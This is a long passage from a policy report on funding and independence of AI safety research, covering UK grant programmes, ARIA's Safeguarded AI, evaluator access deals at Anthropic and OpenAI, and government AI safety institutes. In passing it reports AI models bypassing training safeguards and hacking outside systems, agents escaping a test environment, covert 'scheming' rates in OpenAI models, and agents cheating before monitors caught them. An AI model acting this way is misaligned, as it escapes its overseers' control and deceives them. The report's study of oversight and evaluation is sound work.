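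The fund's future is less clear. In February the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that a second round would open in the summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Universities can't hire people based on a round that may not open, so this was a serious setback for researchers who had spent the spring preparing an application and for the hundreds rejected in the first round.

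### Earlier grants and a managed programme

The institute's earlier systemic safety grants, which the government launched in May 2024 with up to £8.5 million, were for research on how society could withstand the effects of AI. FE News' *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5M research funding set to break new grounds* gives the example of curbing fake images by changing the platforms that spread them, rather than the models that make them. Applicants had to be based in Britain but could work with people abroad.

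The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes how the institute chose 20 winners from more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute then made the final choice. The winners included research on AI agents that operate computers, the training of union workers in AI risks, and the use of AI in courts.

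Each of the twenty winners got a seed grant of up to £200,000. These grants totalled at most £4 million, less than half of the advertised £8.5 million. The government had said at the launch that the best proposals could receive more money later, so the £8.5 million was a ceiling for the whole programme, including any later funding.

The breadth of topics makes success hard to define. A study of judges and a study of telecom networks may both be excellent, yet together they don't answer any one question. Funding such varied work is acceptable if the aim is to find out which problems matter, but it is a poor way to build a particular safeguard.

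By contrast, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme had £59 million and a precise technical goal. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would identify and reduce the risks posed by other AI agents. The gatekeeper would use a specification of what counts as safe and a mathematical model of the part of the world in which an agent acts. It would then prove that the agent's behaviour met the specification within that model, and quantify the remaining risk.

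A guarantee of this kind would be much stronger than a good test score, because a test covers only the cases somebody thought to include. But it would still depend on the model of the world being right. A proof that a controller keeps a power grid stable is of little use if the model leaves out the failure that occurs.

The programme's director, David Dalrymple, planned to have one team develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the call at £18 million. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple concluded that he would probably choose nobody, because frontier models had been improving so fast that he expected many of the capabilities he wanted to arrive anyway. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) described how the agency's chief technology officer responded by asking "What if we just stop it right now?", which they then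 did.

Applicants who had worked on bids presumably had reason to be annoyed, but the decision was probably right, and it followed from the agency's own rules. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan, that an ARIA programme is supposed to pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". The £18 million call no longer met that condition once Dalrymple expected companies to develop the machine learning anyway.

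Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools for checking systems and on their use in cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems, including physical ones that software controls. That goal is useful, but the programme has moved some way from trying to guarantee that an AI agent is itself safe.

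A committee running open grants would have found it much harder to change direction like this. It would also have faced less risk, because 60 separate projects seldom become obsolete for the same reason. A manager with a single goal takes a larger risk and so must have the power to cancel.

### What is in Britain's October 2026 package

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out the package that press reports valued at about £600 million. The items with a stated total cost add up to £621 million.

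| Purpose | Main items | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | AI Biosecurity Lab (£100m), disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) | £165m | 27% |
| Cyber defence | National Cyber Shield (£60m), centre for finding vulnerabilities (£70m) | £130m | 21% |
| AI Security Institute | Testing, research and technical standards | £120m | 19% |
| Industrial policy | Investment in British AI firms (£60m), chip design academy (£18m) | £78m | 13% |
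| Adoption and economics | Local partnerships (£30m), AI Economics Institute (£23m), prize for AI that solves public problems (£15m) | £68m | 11% |
| Mixed procurement | Contracts in health and care, and in AI security, assurance and safe adoption | £60m | 10% |

The shares are rounded. The total leaves out £10 million a year for work on AI and jobs, a cyber centre in Manchester with no stated cost, and the model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't public money. Some press reports, including Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (2026), print the same amounts in euros.

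AI safety research can receive at most £180 million, or 29%, and only if it gets all of the institute's money and the entire procurement budget. The real amount must be lower, because the institute also spends on testing and the procurement scheme also buys technology for hospitals and care services. HM Treasury doesn't say how much of the institute's £120 million will go to outside researchers.

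The biosecurity and cyber money may well prevent more harm per pound than alignment research would. A laboratory that spots an engineered virus early protects people whether or not the attacker used AI. But the laboratory uses AI as a tool, and its work won't explain why a model deceives its users or how to stop it. Counting the whole package as AI safety funding would overstate Britain's spending on those questions at least threefold.

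In the Budget four days later, the government also announced £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports higher Budget figures for cyber defence (£154 million) and British AI firms (£140 million). Neither increase makes much difference. The new unit will mainly handle incidents, though its investigations could give researchers detailed evidence of how real failures happened, which they badly lack.

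### Proposals in the United States

The United States has a larger research system than Britain but no equivalent of the Alignment Project. The National Science Foundation (NSF) previously ran a dedicated safety programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it launched in 2023 with support from Open Philanthropy. In July 2025, a week before Britain launched its fund, the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer.

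The much larger $5 billion Genesis Mission funds the use of AI in science. It could help chemists find a better battery material without making any AI system safer, so it should be counted separately from safety research.

In the memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon proposes matching each instrument to how well people understand the problem. The NSF would fund research on basic questions through its existing schemes for quick, small grants. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would help run riskier programmes with national security uses. Where researchers can define a technical milestone, such as a secure environment for training large models on thousands of chips, the government could make an advance market commitment or set up an organisation to pursue that one goal.

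Kraprayoon argues for fast grants by citing an older NSF scheme in which more than 10% of projects led to "transformative" results. The memo doesn't give the rate for ordinary grants, so it's hard to know how much the speed helped.

The plan also includes a fellowship costing about $40 million a year. One track would support doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and the other would hire researchers for fixed terms to award fast grants. The second track seems more original, since it would let people who still know the field make funding decisions and would train future programme managers. The fellowship could start as a $5–10 million pilot under existing law. Agencies could fund the wider plan by redirecting 5–10% of their AI research budgets.

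The plan centres on a consortium, led by DARPA and the NSF, intended to give researchers access to models. Companies would contribute this access and computing credits. In return, they would get early use of the results, keep full rights to exploit them commercially, and have publicly funded researchers working on their "deployment challenges".

That bargain might persuade companies to join, but it weakens the case for public funding, since companies already have a reason to solve problems that hinder product deployment. The consortium would need to reserve part of its budget for research that no member had requested, or taxpayers could end up funding ordinary product development.

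Canada and Australia have taken a cheaper approach by backing the British fund through their own institutes. The public-good argument supports this kind of sharing, but the arrangement leaves them subject to British decisions, including whether to hold another round.

### Can a state buy safety?

*Independent AGI Safety Companies* goes further than any of these programmes. Its government-funded companies would supply particular products:

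- secure environments for testing advanced AI, known as sandboxes
- tripwires that shut a system down if it behaves dangerously
- tools for examining a model's reasoning
- teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses (red-teaming)
- certification before release
- monitoring afterwards

Governments would set up national companies by 2026 and an international network by 2028. They would aim for worldwide adoption of mandatory third-party certification by 2030.

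The proposal's main argument is that safety teams at companies building AGI are always under pressure because delaying a release loses money, and that a company forbidden to build AGI would not have this problem. According to the proposal, rival countries would also trust such a company more and could share its methods without revealing how their own systems work. The proposal lists enforcement, mistrust between governments and a shortage of skilled people as obstacles.

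It says much less about what the government would write in the contract, and the answer differs from product to product.

A sandbox is the easiest to specify, because the buyer can require that nothing inside it reach the internet, then hire experts to try to break out. But passing this test only shows that the sandbox can contain attackers no more capable than those experts. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A sandbox contract would have to raise the standard as models improved.

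Tripwires need a definition of dangerous behaviour. A model can do harm without setting off a tripwire if the definition is too narrow, and a definition that is too broad will keep stopping harmless work until somebody turns the tripwire off. A buyer could specify a maximum rate of false alarms, but measuring the rate of missed disasters requires examples, and the most serious kinds haven't happened yet.

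It is easy to pay for red-teaming by the hour but hard to pay for it by result, because a team that finds nothing may have tested a safe system or may just have been weak. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing specifications for top-tier red-teaming, which suggests that buyers don't yet have good ones. Several of its contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells red-teaming, and the paper discloses that the recommendation could expand the firm's market. They are probably right that specifications are needed, but a government shouldn't let sellers write them alone.

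Tools for examining a model's reasoning are harder still. A company could deliver a dashboard that gives a clear explanation of every decision, and the customer would have no reliable way to check that the explanations were true. Certification depends on all the other products, so it can't be defined more precisely than they are.

A state can therefore buy skilled people's time and components with testable properties, but it can't yet order a "safe AGI" and verify that it has received one. For most of the products on the list, it would do better to fund research into tests first and write purchase contracts once the tests exist. Britain's mixed procurement scheme, which includes AI assurance, may show how much officials can achieve with present methods.

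ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a warning for anyone who wants to move faster. ARIA had a technically expert director, a precise goal and plenty of money, but part of the plan became outdated before the agency had chosen a team. A government company with a permanent charter and a fixed list of products would find it harder to notice such a change, and harder still to act on it.

### Speed, pay and political reversal

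British programmes aim to decide on grants quickly, although people who prefer private funding often say that governments are too slow for a field that changes every few months. The Alignment Project's timetable allowed about ten weeks between the first deadline and the last date for a decision. The UK AI Security Institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which DSIT launched in March 2025, promised a similar timetable. The institute's *Grants* allows two to four weeks for the first sift, typically two weeks to develop the full application, and up to four more for a decision. These timetables are shorter than the five months that an American philanthropist described to the Paris Peace Forum as a best case, although that estimate included payment.

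These are planned times, and signing contracts adds to them. The Alignment Project announced its winners three months after its planned decision date. Even so, the evidence suggests that an agency can move quickly if it designs its process for speed. Speed also has drawbacks, as the one-week sift of more than 800 applications shows.

Low pay is a stronger objection to hiring researchers as civil servants than to giving grants. Someone with a grant can stay at a university or nonprofit, on the salary it pays, and the Alignment Project's grants can cover salaries. But a typical award of £450,000 won't pay several people for long at the rates a frontier developer offers. Public funders can attract researchers who value the freedom to publish or would rather not work for a developer, but they will lose many who mainly want money or the most computing power. The proposed safety companies would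 face the full problem, because they would need permanent staff with the same skills as staff at the companies they audited.

The worry about political reversal is well founded, and Britain's record shows that it can happen even when the government isn't hostile. The institute shelved the Alignment Project's second round in the same year the government promised it an extra £120 million. Officials changed how they wanted to spend the money, and outside researchers had no say.

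Governments can protect a programme by committing money for several years. The UK government, for example, has committed up to £40 million over six years to a new Fundamental AI Research Lab. Kraprayoon suggests that the US Congress write the proposed fellowship into law so that it could survive changes of staff. Having several funders also helps, since a foundation or a foreign institute can keep funding the programme if one government withdraws.

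However, protecting a programme from cancellation by ministers can also prevent its managers from stopping it when its goal goes out of date. Safeguarded AI benefited because someone had the power to drop an £18 million call within days of its deadline. The best compromise is probably to guarantee the total budget for several years and honour every grant already signed, but leave the choice of projects open to revision. Researchers could then plan on there being another funding round, even if they couldn't be sure of its subject.

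## What makes safety research independent

Safety research is independent when no interested party controls it. A researcher can be independent in some parts of her work but not others. For example, a government grant can pay her salary without providing a model to study, and a company that supplies the model may also decide what she can see and publish.

### Money, access, staffing and publication

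Funding is independent if nobody with a stake in the findings can cut it off. Access is independent if researchers can examine a model without relying on the developer's goodwill. Staffing is independent if the developer has no say in who does the work and the researchers have no personal reason to please it. Publication is independent if the researchers decide what to report and when.

METR, the nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is more independent of developers in its funding than in its access to models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it hard for a developer to put pressure on it through fees. But METR can study an unreleased model only if the developer lets it in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with AI companies, acknowledges that the need for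 good relations with them influenced the exercise's design and smaller decisions. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases chose not to make an unflattering claim.

METR also appears willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In a May 2026 review of how Anthropic had assessed the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic still gave METR employee-like access five months later, so at least one harsh review didn't end their relationship, although outsiders can't know how many other criticisms METR softened.

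METR's staffing is also open to question. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. That standard may be unrealistic in a field with so few qualified people, but the ties are still a reason to want a second evaluator whose staff have different social ties.

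A safety team inside a developer has excellent access, but the company hires and pays everyone on it. If the company let the team publish whatever it liked but not delay a release, the team would have independence of publication without authority over the product. Independence and authority are easy to confuse, but a company executive can stop a release without being independent at all.

A safety team's right to publish is more useful before a release than after it. If the team has to wait until a month after the release, customers and officials learn about a danger only once they have been exposed to it, whereas publishing a week before would give them time to react. Even state evaluators run into this problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six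 hours of expert work but couldn't properly test their final version.

### Does the best work need insiders?

The argument against depending on a developer for money or further access to its models is that it gives researchers a reason to go easy on the developer. The developer gains when a study finds its product safe and may lose sales when a study finds it dangerous. Outsiders usually can't check for bias by repeating the study, because the evidence is confidential, so they should put less trust in favourable findings from dependent researchers.

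In the best-known precedent, from financial auditing, Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts, and it overlooked signs of fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites this case and research showing that such incentives bias auditors towards conclusions that suit management. AI evaluators may face stronger pressure than auditors, because the law requires big companies to have an audit, while an AI developer can often refuse to give an evaluator access.

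The opposing argument is that outsiders will miss too much. Dangerous behaviour may appear during training or while a company is using a model internally, before outsiders can try the model. Finding the cause can require intermediate versions of the model, the training data, a lot of computing power, and engineers who remember why they made a particular change.

An investigation of OpenAI in summer 2026 shows how much a short visit can miss. That July, a group of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement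 they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

Both arguments can be correct. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. An evaluator with deep access would find such a flaw 80% of the time, and one working from outside would find it 30% of the time. Neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. The last column gives the chance that the model is flawed when the evaluator has reported no problem.

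| Evaluator | Finds the flaw | Reports it, if found | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, deep access | 80% | 100% | 5% |
| Dependent, deep access | 80% | 50% | 13% |
| Independent, shallow access | 30% | 100% | 15% |

In this example, an insider who hides half of what she finds is still slightly more useful than an honest outsider, but she would be less useful if she hid two-thirds. The public can often learn how much access an evaluator had, but not how much it held back, so written guarantees about publication are especially valuable when access is deep.

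The 80% may also be too high. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that tests often can't predict how a system will behave in the real world, and that evaluation gets less accurate as systems become more complex. Even a fully independent evaluator with complete access could therefore find no problems in a dangerous model.

### What companies publish about themselves

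Companies do publish some bad news about their own products. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported tests for "scheming", in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. They looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports covert action rates of 13% for OpenAI's o3 model and 8.7% for o4-mini. The researchers also found problematic behaviour in models from Google and Anthropic.

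They then trained versions of the two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. OpenAI cautioned that serious failures still occurred, and that the models might have behaved better because they had learned to recognise tests more often.

This work supports the case for insiders, because outsiders can't retrain a company's unreleased or closed models without the company's help. It is weaker evidence that companies are candid, because OpenAI announced the problem together with a promising treatment, and a problem with no treatment is harder to publish. Anthropic's paper on automated researchers likewise reported both that its agents had cheated and how the monitors had caught them. Such papers show that companies will publish some of their embarrassing findings, but not what share.

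### Money from the companies

Companies can fund outside researchers through an intermediary, so that the company doesn't choose who gets the money. The AI Safety Fund, worth over $10 million, draws on corporate and philanthropic money and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, at first operated the fund independently. Applicants therefore dealt with an organisation that had no AI product to protect. This independence would be lost if an industry body ran such a fund itself, because it would be choosing who studies its own members.

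The OpenAI Foundation is a much larger source of funding and has closer ties to a developer. This nonprofit oversees OpenAI, and a committee of its board is responsible for scrutinising the company's safety work. Its 2026 commitment, reported as $1 billion, also covers life sciences. The *ai safety funder bulletin* counts only about $250 million of it towards AI safety, and the amount for safety research must be smaller.

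The foundation selects its grantees itself, and much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI. If a grantee's findings lowered the value of OpenAI, the foundation would have less to give away. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund, which would also hold company shares, could have the same problem. Either funder could reduce the problem by selling shares early or letting an outside panel choose the grants.

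Nvidia has promised $250 million over five years for research in Britain. This is also company money, though it comes from a supplier that sells chips to most of the frontier developers. Even if all of it went to AI research, safety research could receive at most $50 million a year. Before treating the pledge as independent support, a researcher would want to know how much Nvidia had reserved for safety and whether its own staff would choose the projects.

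### A few large donors

Philanthropy frees researchers from relying on company fees, but most of it comes from very few donors. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 73% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and is expected to supply about 56% in 2026. Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy together are expected to supply 75% in 2026. These percentages are rough, but the field is still far from having a wide donor base.

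If Coefficient Giving cut its expected 2026 grants by a third, the field would lose about $333 million. To fill the gap, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences would have to more than double their combined expected giving. The collapse of FTX's research fund in 2022 showed how suddenly funding can disappear. A change in a funder's strategy can do similar damage more slowly, and it can also change which questions researchers study.

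Donors also have ties to companies. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also invested in the round. These investments don't show that anyone steered a grant to protect Anthropic. But an evaluator that refuses Anthropic's fees and then accepts money from its early investors is less independent of the company than it appears from its accounts, and should disclose the connection.

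Reliable donors don't make a research centre independent if another institution controls it. Annual funding for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an influential centre for research on AI governance, grew from about £1 million to several million, much of it from philanthropists, but the university closed the institute in April 2024. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, argues that it closed because an interdisciplinary centre with its own funding and public profile didn't fit the way the university managed departments, not because of poor work or lack of money.

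### Pooled funds, endowments and nonprofit laboratories

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier developers to pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the leading companies of 2025, that would have been about $10–50 million each, roughly what a large American company pays for a financial audit. Because the contribution would be a percentage, the fund would grow with the industry.

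An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from companies and civil society. Assessors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming. They would have to use approved methods, and the fund would rotate those who had worked with a single company for too long. They could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

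The proposal is inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The example suggests that an industry can pay for honest inspection of itself. But boiler owners had a direct interest in preventing explosions on their own premises, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people elsewhere.

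A pooled fund would mostly solve the problem of fees, because an assessor could criticise one company without losing its income. It would do less about access, since a company could still refuse to open its systems. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough access, and suggest secure environments and encrypted analysis to protect trade secrets. A voluntary fund would also give companies as a group some leverage, since they could stop contributing.

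The rules for assessors would be hard to apply in such a small field. Requiring a track record favours the few evaluators to which developers have already given access, and rotating assessors requires several qualified replacements. Agreed standards could make it easier for newcomers to qualify. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the evaluation institute AVERI, launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four levels of assurance that an audit could provide.

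Wallsten proposes an irrevocable endowment, so that the donor cannot later use the money to reward or punish the research. It would support about 14 resident scholars and cost roughly $12 million a year. The scholars would work outside universities and away from political capitals. They would study the incentives of companies and governments, for instance by assessing each year whether AI developers' safety policies constrain the developers' behavior.

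Wallsten avoids the access problem by choosing questions that don't need private models or training data. This is sensible for research on competition and regulation, but it would not help someone trying to find out why a model deceives people. An endowed institute like his would therefore complement technical safety research but could not replace evaluators who examine models.

If the institute spent 4–5% of its endowment each year, it would need $240–300 million. That is close to the $280 million irrevocable trust that Wallsten cites for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. The largest donors could afford this, but they would have to give up the power to correct a mistake, and an endowed institute can spend decades on unimportant work. Wallsten proposes outside reviews, and says the design should change or end if the research has informed no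 real decision within five years.

An endowment doesn't remove the donor's influence over how the institution is set up. Wallsten points out that founders choose the first board and the research mandate, and that these choices can outlast any promise not to interfere. Having several founding donors would help, especially if none of them could appoint a majority of the board.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed that governments fund nonprofit laboratories to do technical safety research. A laboratory that trained its own models could study them without a developer's permission. It would also have its own engineers, which partly answers the argument that the best research has to happen inside companies. The main difficulty is cost, because studying the dangers of frontier models may require models of nearly the same size.

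Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is a partial test of the idea. It is building its own system, so it can decide what to investigate without asking a developer, and it has no commercial product that bad results would harm. But it is a single organisation, and its public support includes a grant from the Alignment Project, which AI companies help to fund. Its work can show whether a nonprofit can do good technical research, but not yet whether governments would fund a set of such laboratories on the scale Bengio had in mind.

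### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. According to the passage Gyges quotes, they would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord that called for an external auditor or evaluator but left the companies to decide the details.

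Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing that the evaluators would reveal trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then softened its position, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

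Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was redacted. The company encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant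 business with the company they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it may not be dependent in the strict sense. But the consultants who manage the Anthropic account would probably still want to keep it.

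At OpenAI, a dispute over contact with evaluators came before any agreement. In October the company fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Whichever side is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an evaluator less, and a contract granting access to documents can't make up for that.

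On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations. The main terms at the two companies differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and questions, for four months | Own conclusions; OpenAI can withhold supporting evidence |
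| Transluce | OpenAI | A few models and selected safety tests, for six weeks | Own report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR is to examine OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities for examining that run, but it and OpenAI were still negotiating a second, broader assessment at the time of the report.

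Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually complete account of the pilot's terms. The nonprofit takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it can ask for more and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings, including results on internal models that the public won't see, will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

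Limits on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees may matter as much as the limits on data. Apollo needs permission to speak to any employee OpenAI hasn't selected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

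Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. None of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was a central purpose of the scheme Altman had agreed to match. That criticism seems fair, but the pilots could still produce valuable research, particularly Apollo's work on whether training encourages models to undermine human control. Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

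Evaluators at both companies have gained access and, in some cases, strong rights to explain what they couldn't see or publish. METR used such a right to disclose the redactions in its report on AI-accelerated research at Anthropic. Readers knew to be cautious but still couldn't check the conclusions for themselves.

The companies have given up much less control over who evaluates them. They choose the organisations and can decline to renew an agreement after a critical report. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't replace its supervisor with a more lenient one. An evaluator in METR's position can reduce this risk by keeping its own funding and publishing the reasons if its access ends. It would need a law, or a contract that the developer couldn't cancel on its own, to guarantee access against the developer's wishes.

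## Government AI safety institutes

Most governments that test advanced AI do so through AI safety institutes and rely on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily, though a law could require it. An institute also does its own research on AI risks, advises ministers, and exchanges methods and results with its counterparts abroad. Unlike a regulator, it can't fine a developer or forbid a release. It also differs from a grant agency, which chooses between other people's proposals and seldom runs experiments itself. Some institutions mix these roles. The British institute hands out grants, including those of the Alignment Project, and the European Union's AI Office both tests models and enforces the law.

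### The first wave and what followed

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the seven bodies that existed by autumn 2024. It groups those in Britain, the United States and Japan into a "first wave" that grew out of the Bletchley summit. These three were technical government bodies without regulatory powers. They dealt with the safety of advanced AI and left its other effects to other agencies. Their central activity was testing, and the paper sorts their related work into research, standards (mostly written procedures that developers can choose to follow) and cooperation with industry and other governments.

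| Jurisdiction | Main activities in 2024 | Reported funding | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Testing, research, international coordination | £100m until 2030 | First wave |
| United States | Testing, standards | $10m for 2024/25 | First wave |
| Japan | Testing, standards | Unclear | First wave |
| European Union | Regulation, codes of practice, testing | €46.5m to set up | Same period, but a regulator |
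| Singapore | Research | $37m to set up, in 2022 | Possibly similar |
| Canada | Testing | C$50m | Possibly similar |
| France | Research, innovation, testing | Unclear | Possibly a new type |

The funding figures cover different periods, so they can't serve as a ranking.

Critics at the time thought the institutes were too specialised, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and might be less impartial because of their closeness to industry. Araujo and colleagues also suggested that a second wave of institutes might promote innovation or AI's benefits alongside safety, which might appeal to developing countries, but they had too little information to analyse this possibility. Two first-wave institutes dropped "Safety" from their names in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one became the AI Security Institute. The model has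 still spread, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten countries besides Britain.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute began in April 2023 as a government taskforce with an initial £100 million, and became permanent that November. It belonged to the science department until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, oversees it.

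The UK institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests leading AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says that the government committed £240 million to it in 2025. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 would nearly triple the annual budget if the institute received it all in one year, or raise it by about 45% if spread over four years.

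By 2024 the institute employed dozens of researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting top technical people to government even though it pays less than private companies. They also say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, when developers can still fix them cheaply.

The institute gets these models through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. In return, the developers receive free expert testing and can say that a government has examined their product. Narayan told the journalist Paul Sandle in summer 2026 that he would consider regulation if it began to seem a better way to keep that access.

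The name changed on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke at the Munich Security Conference. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

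The new name seems to have narrowed what ministers said about the institute more than what its researchers did. Kyle said that the institute's work wouldn't change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the focus had been on security from the start, but this was only partly true. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had also studied how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce social biases when emergency services use it, because the previous prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had asked it to. The wider research continued in 2025. That December the institute published a large study of political persuasion by chatbots in *Science*, and reported that nearly a tenth of British people used AI systems for emotional purposes every week.

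### A test that lasted five hours

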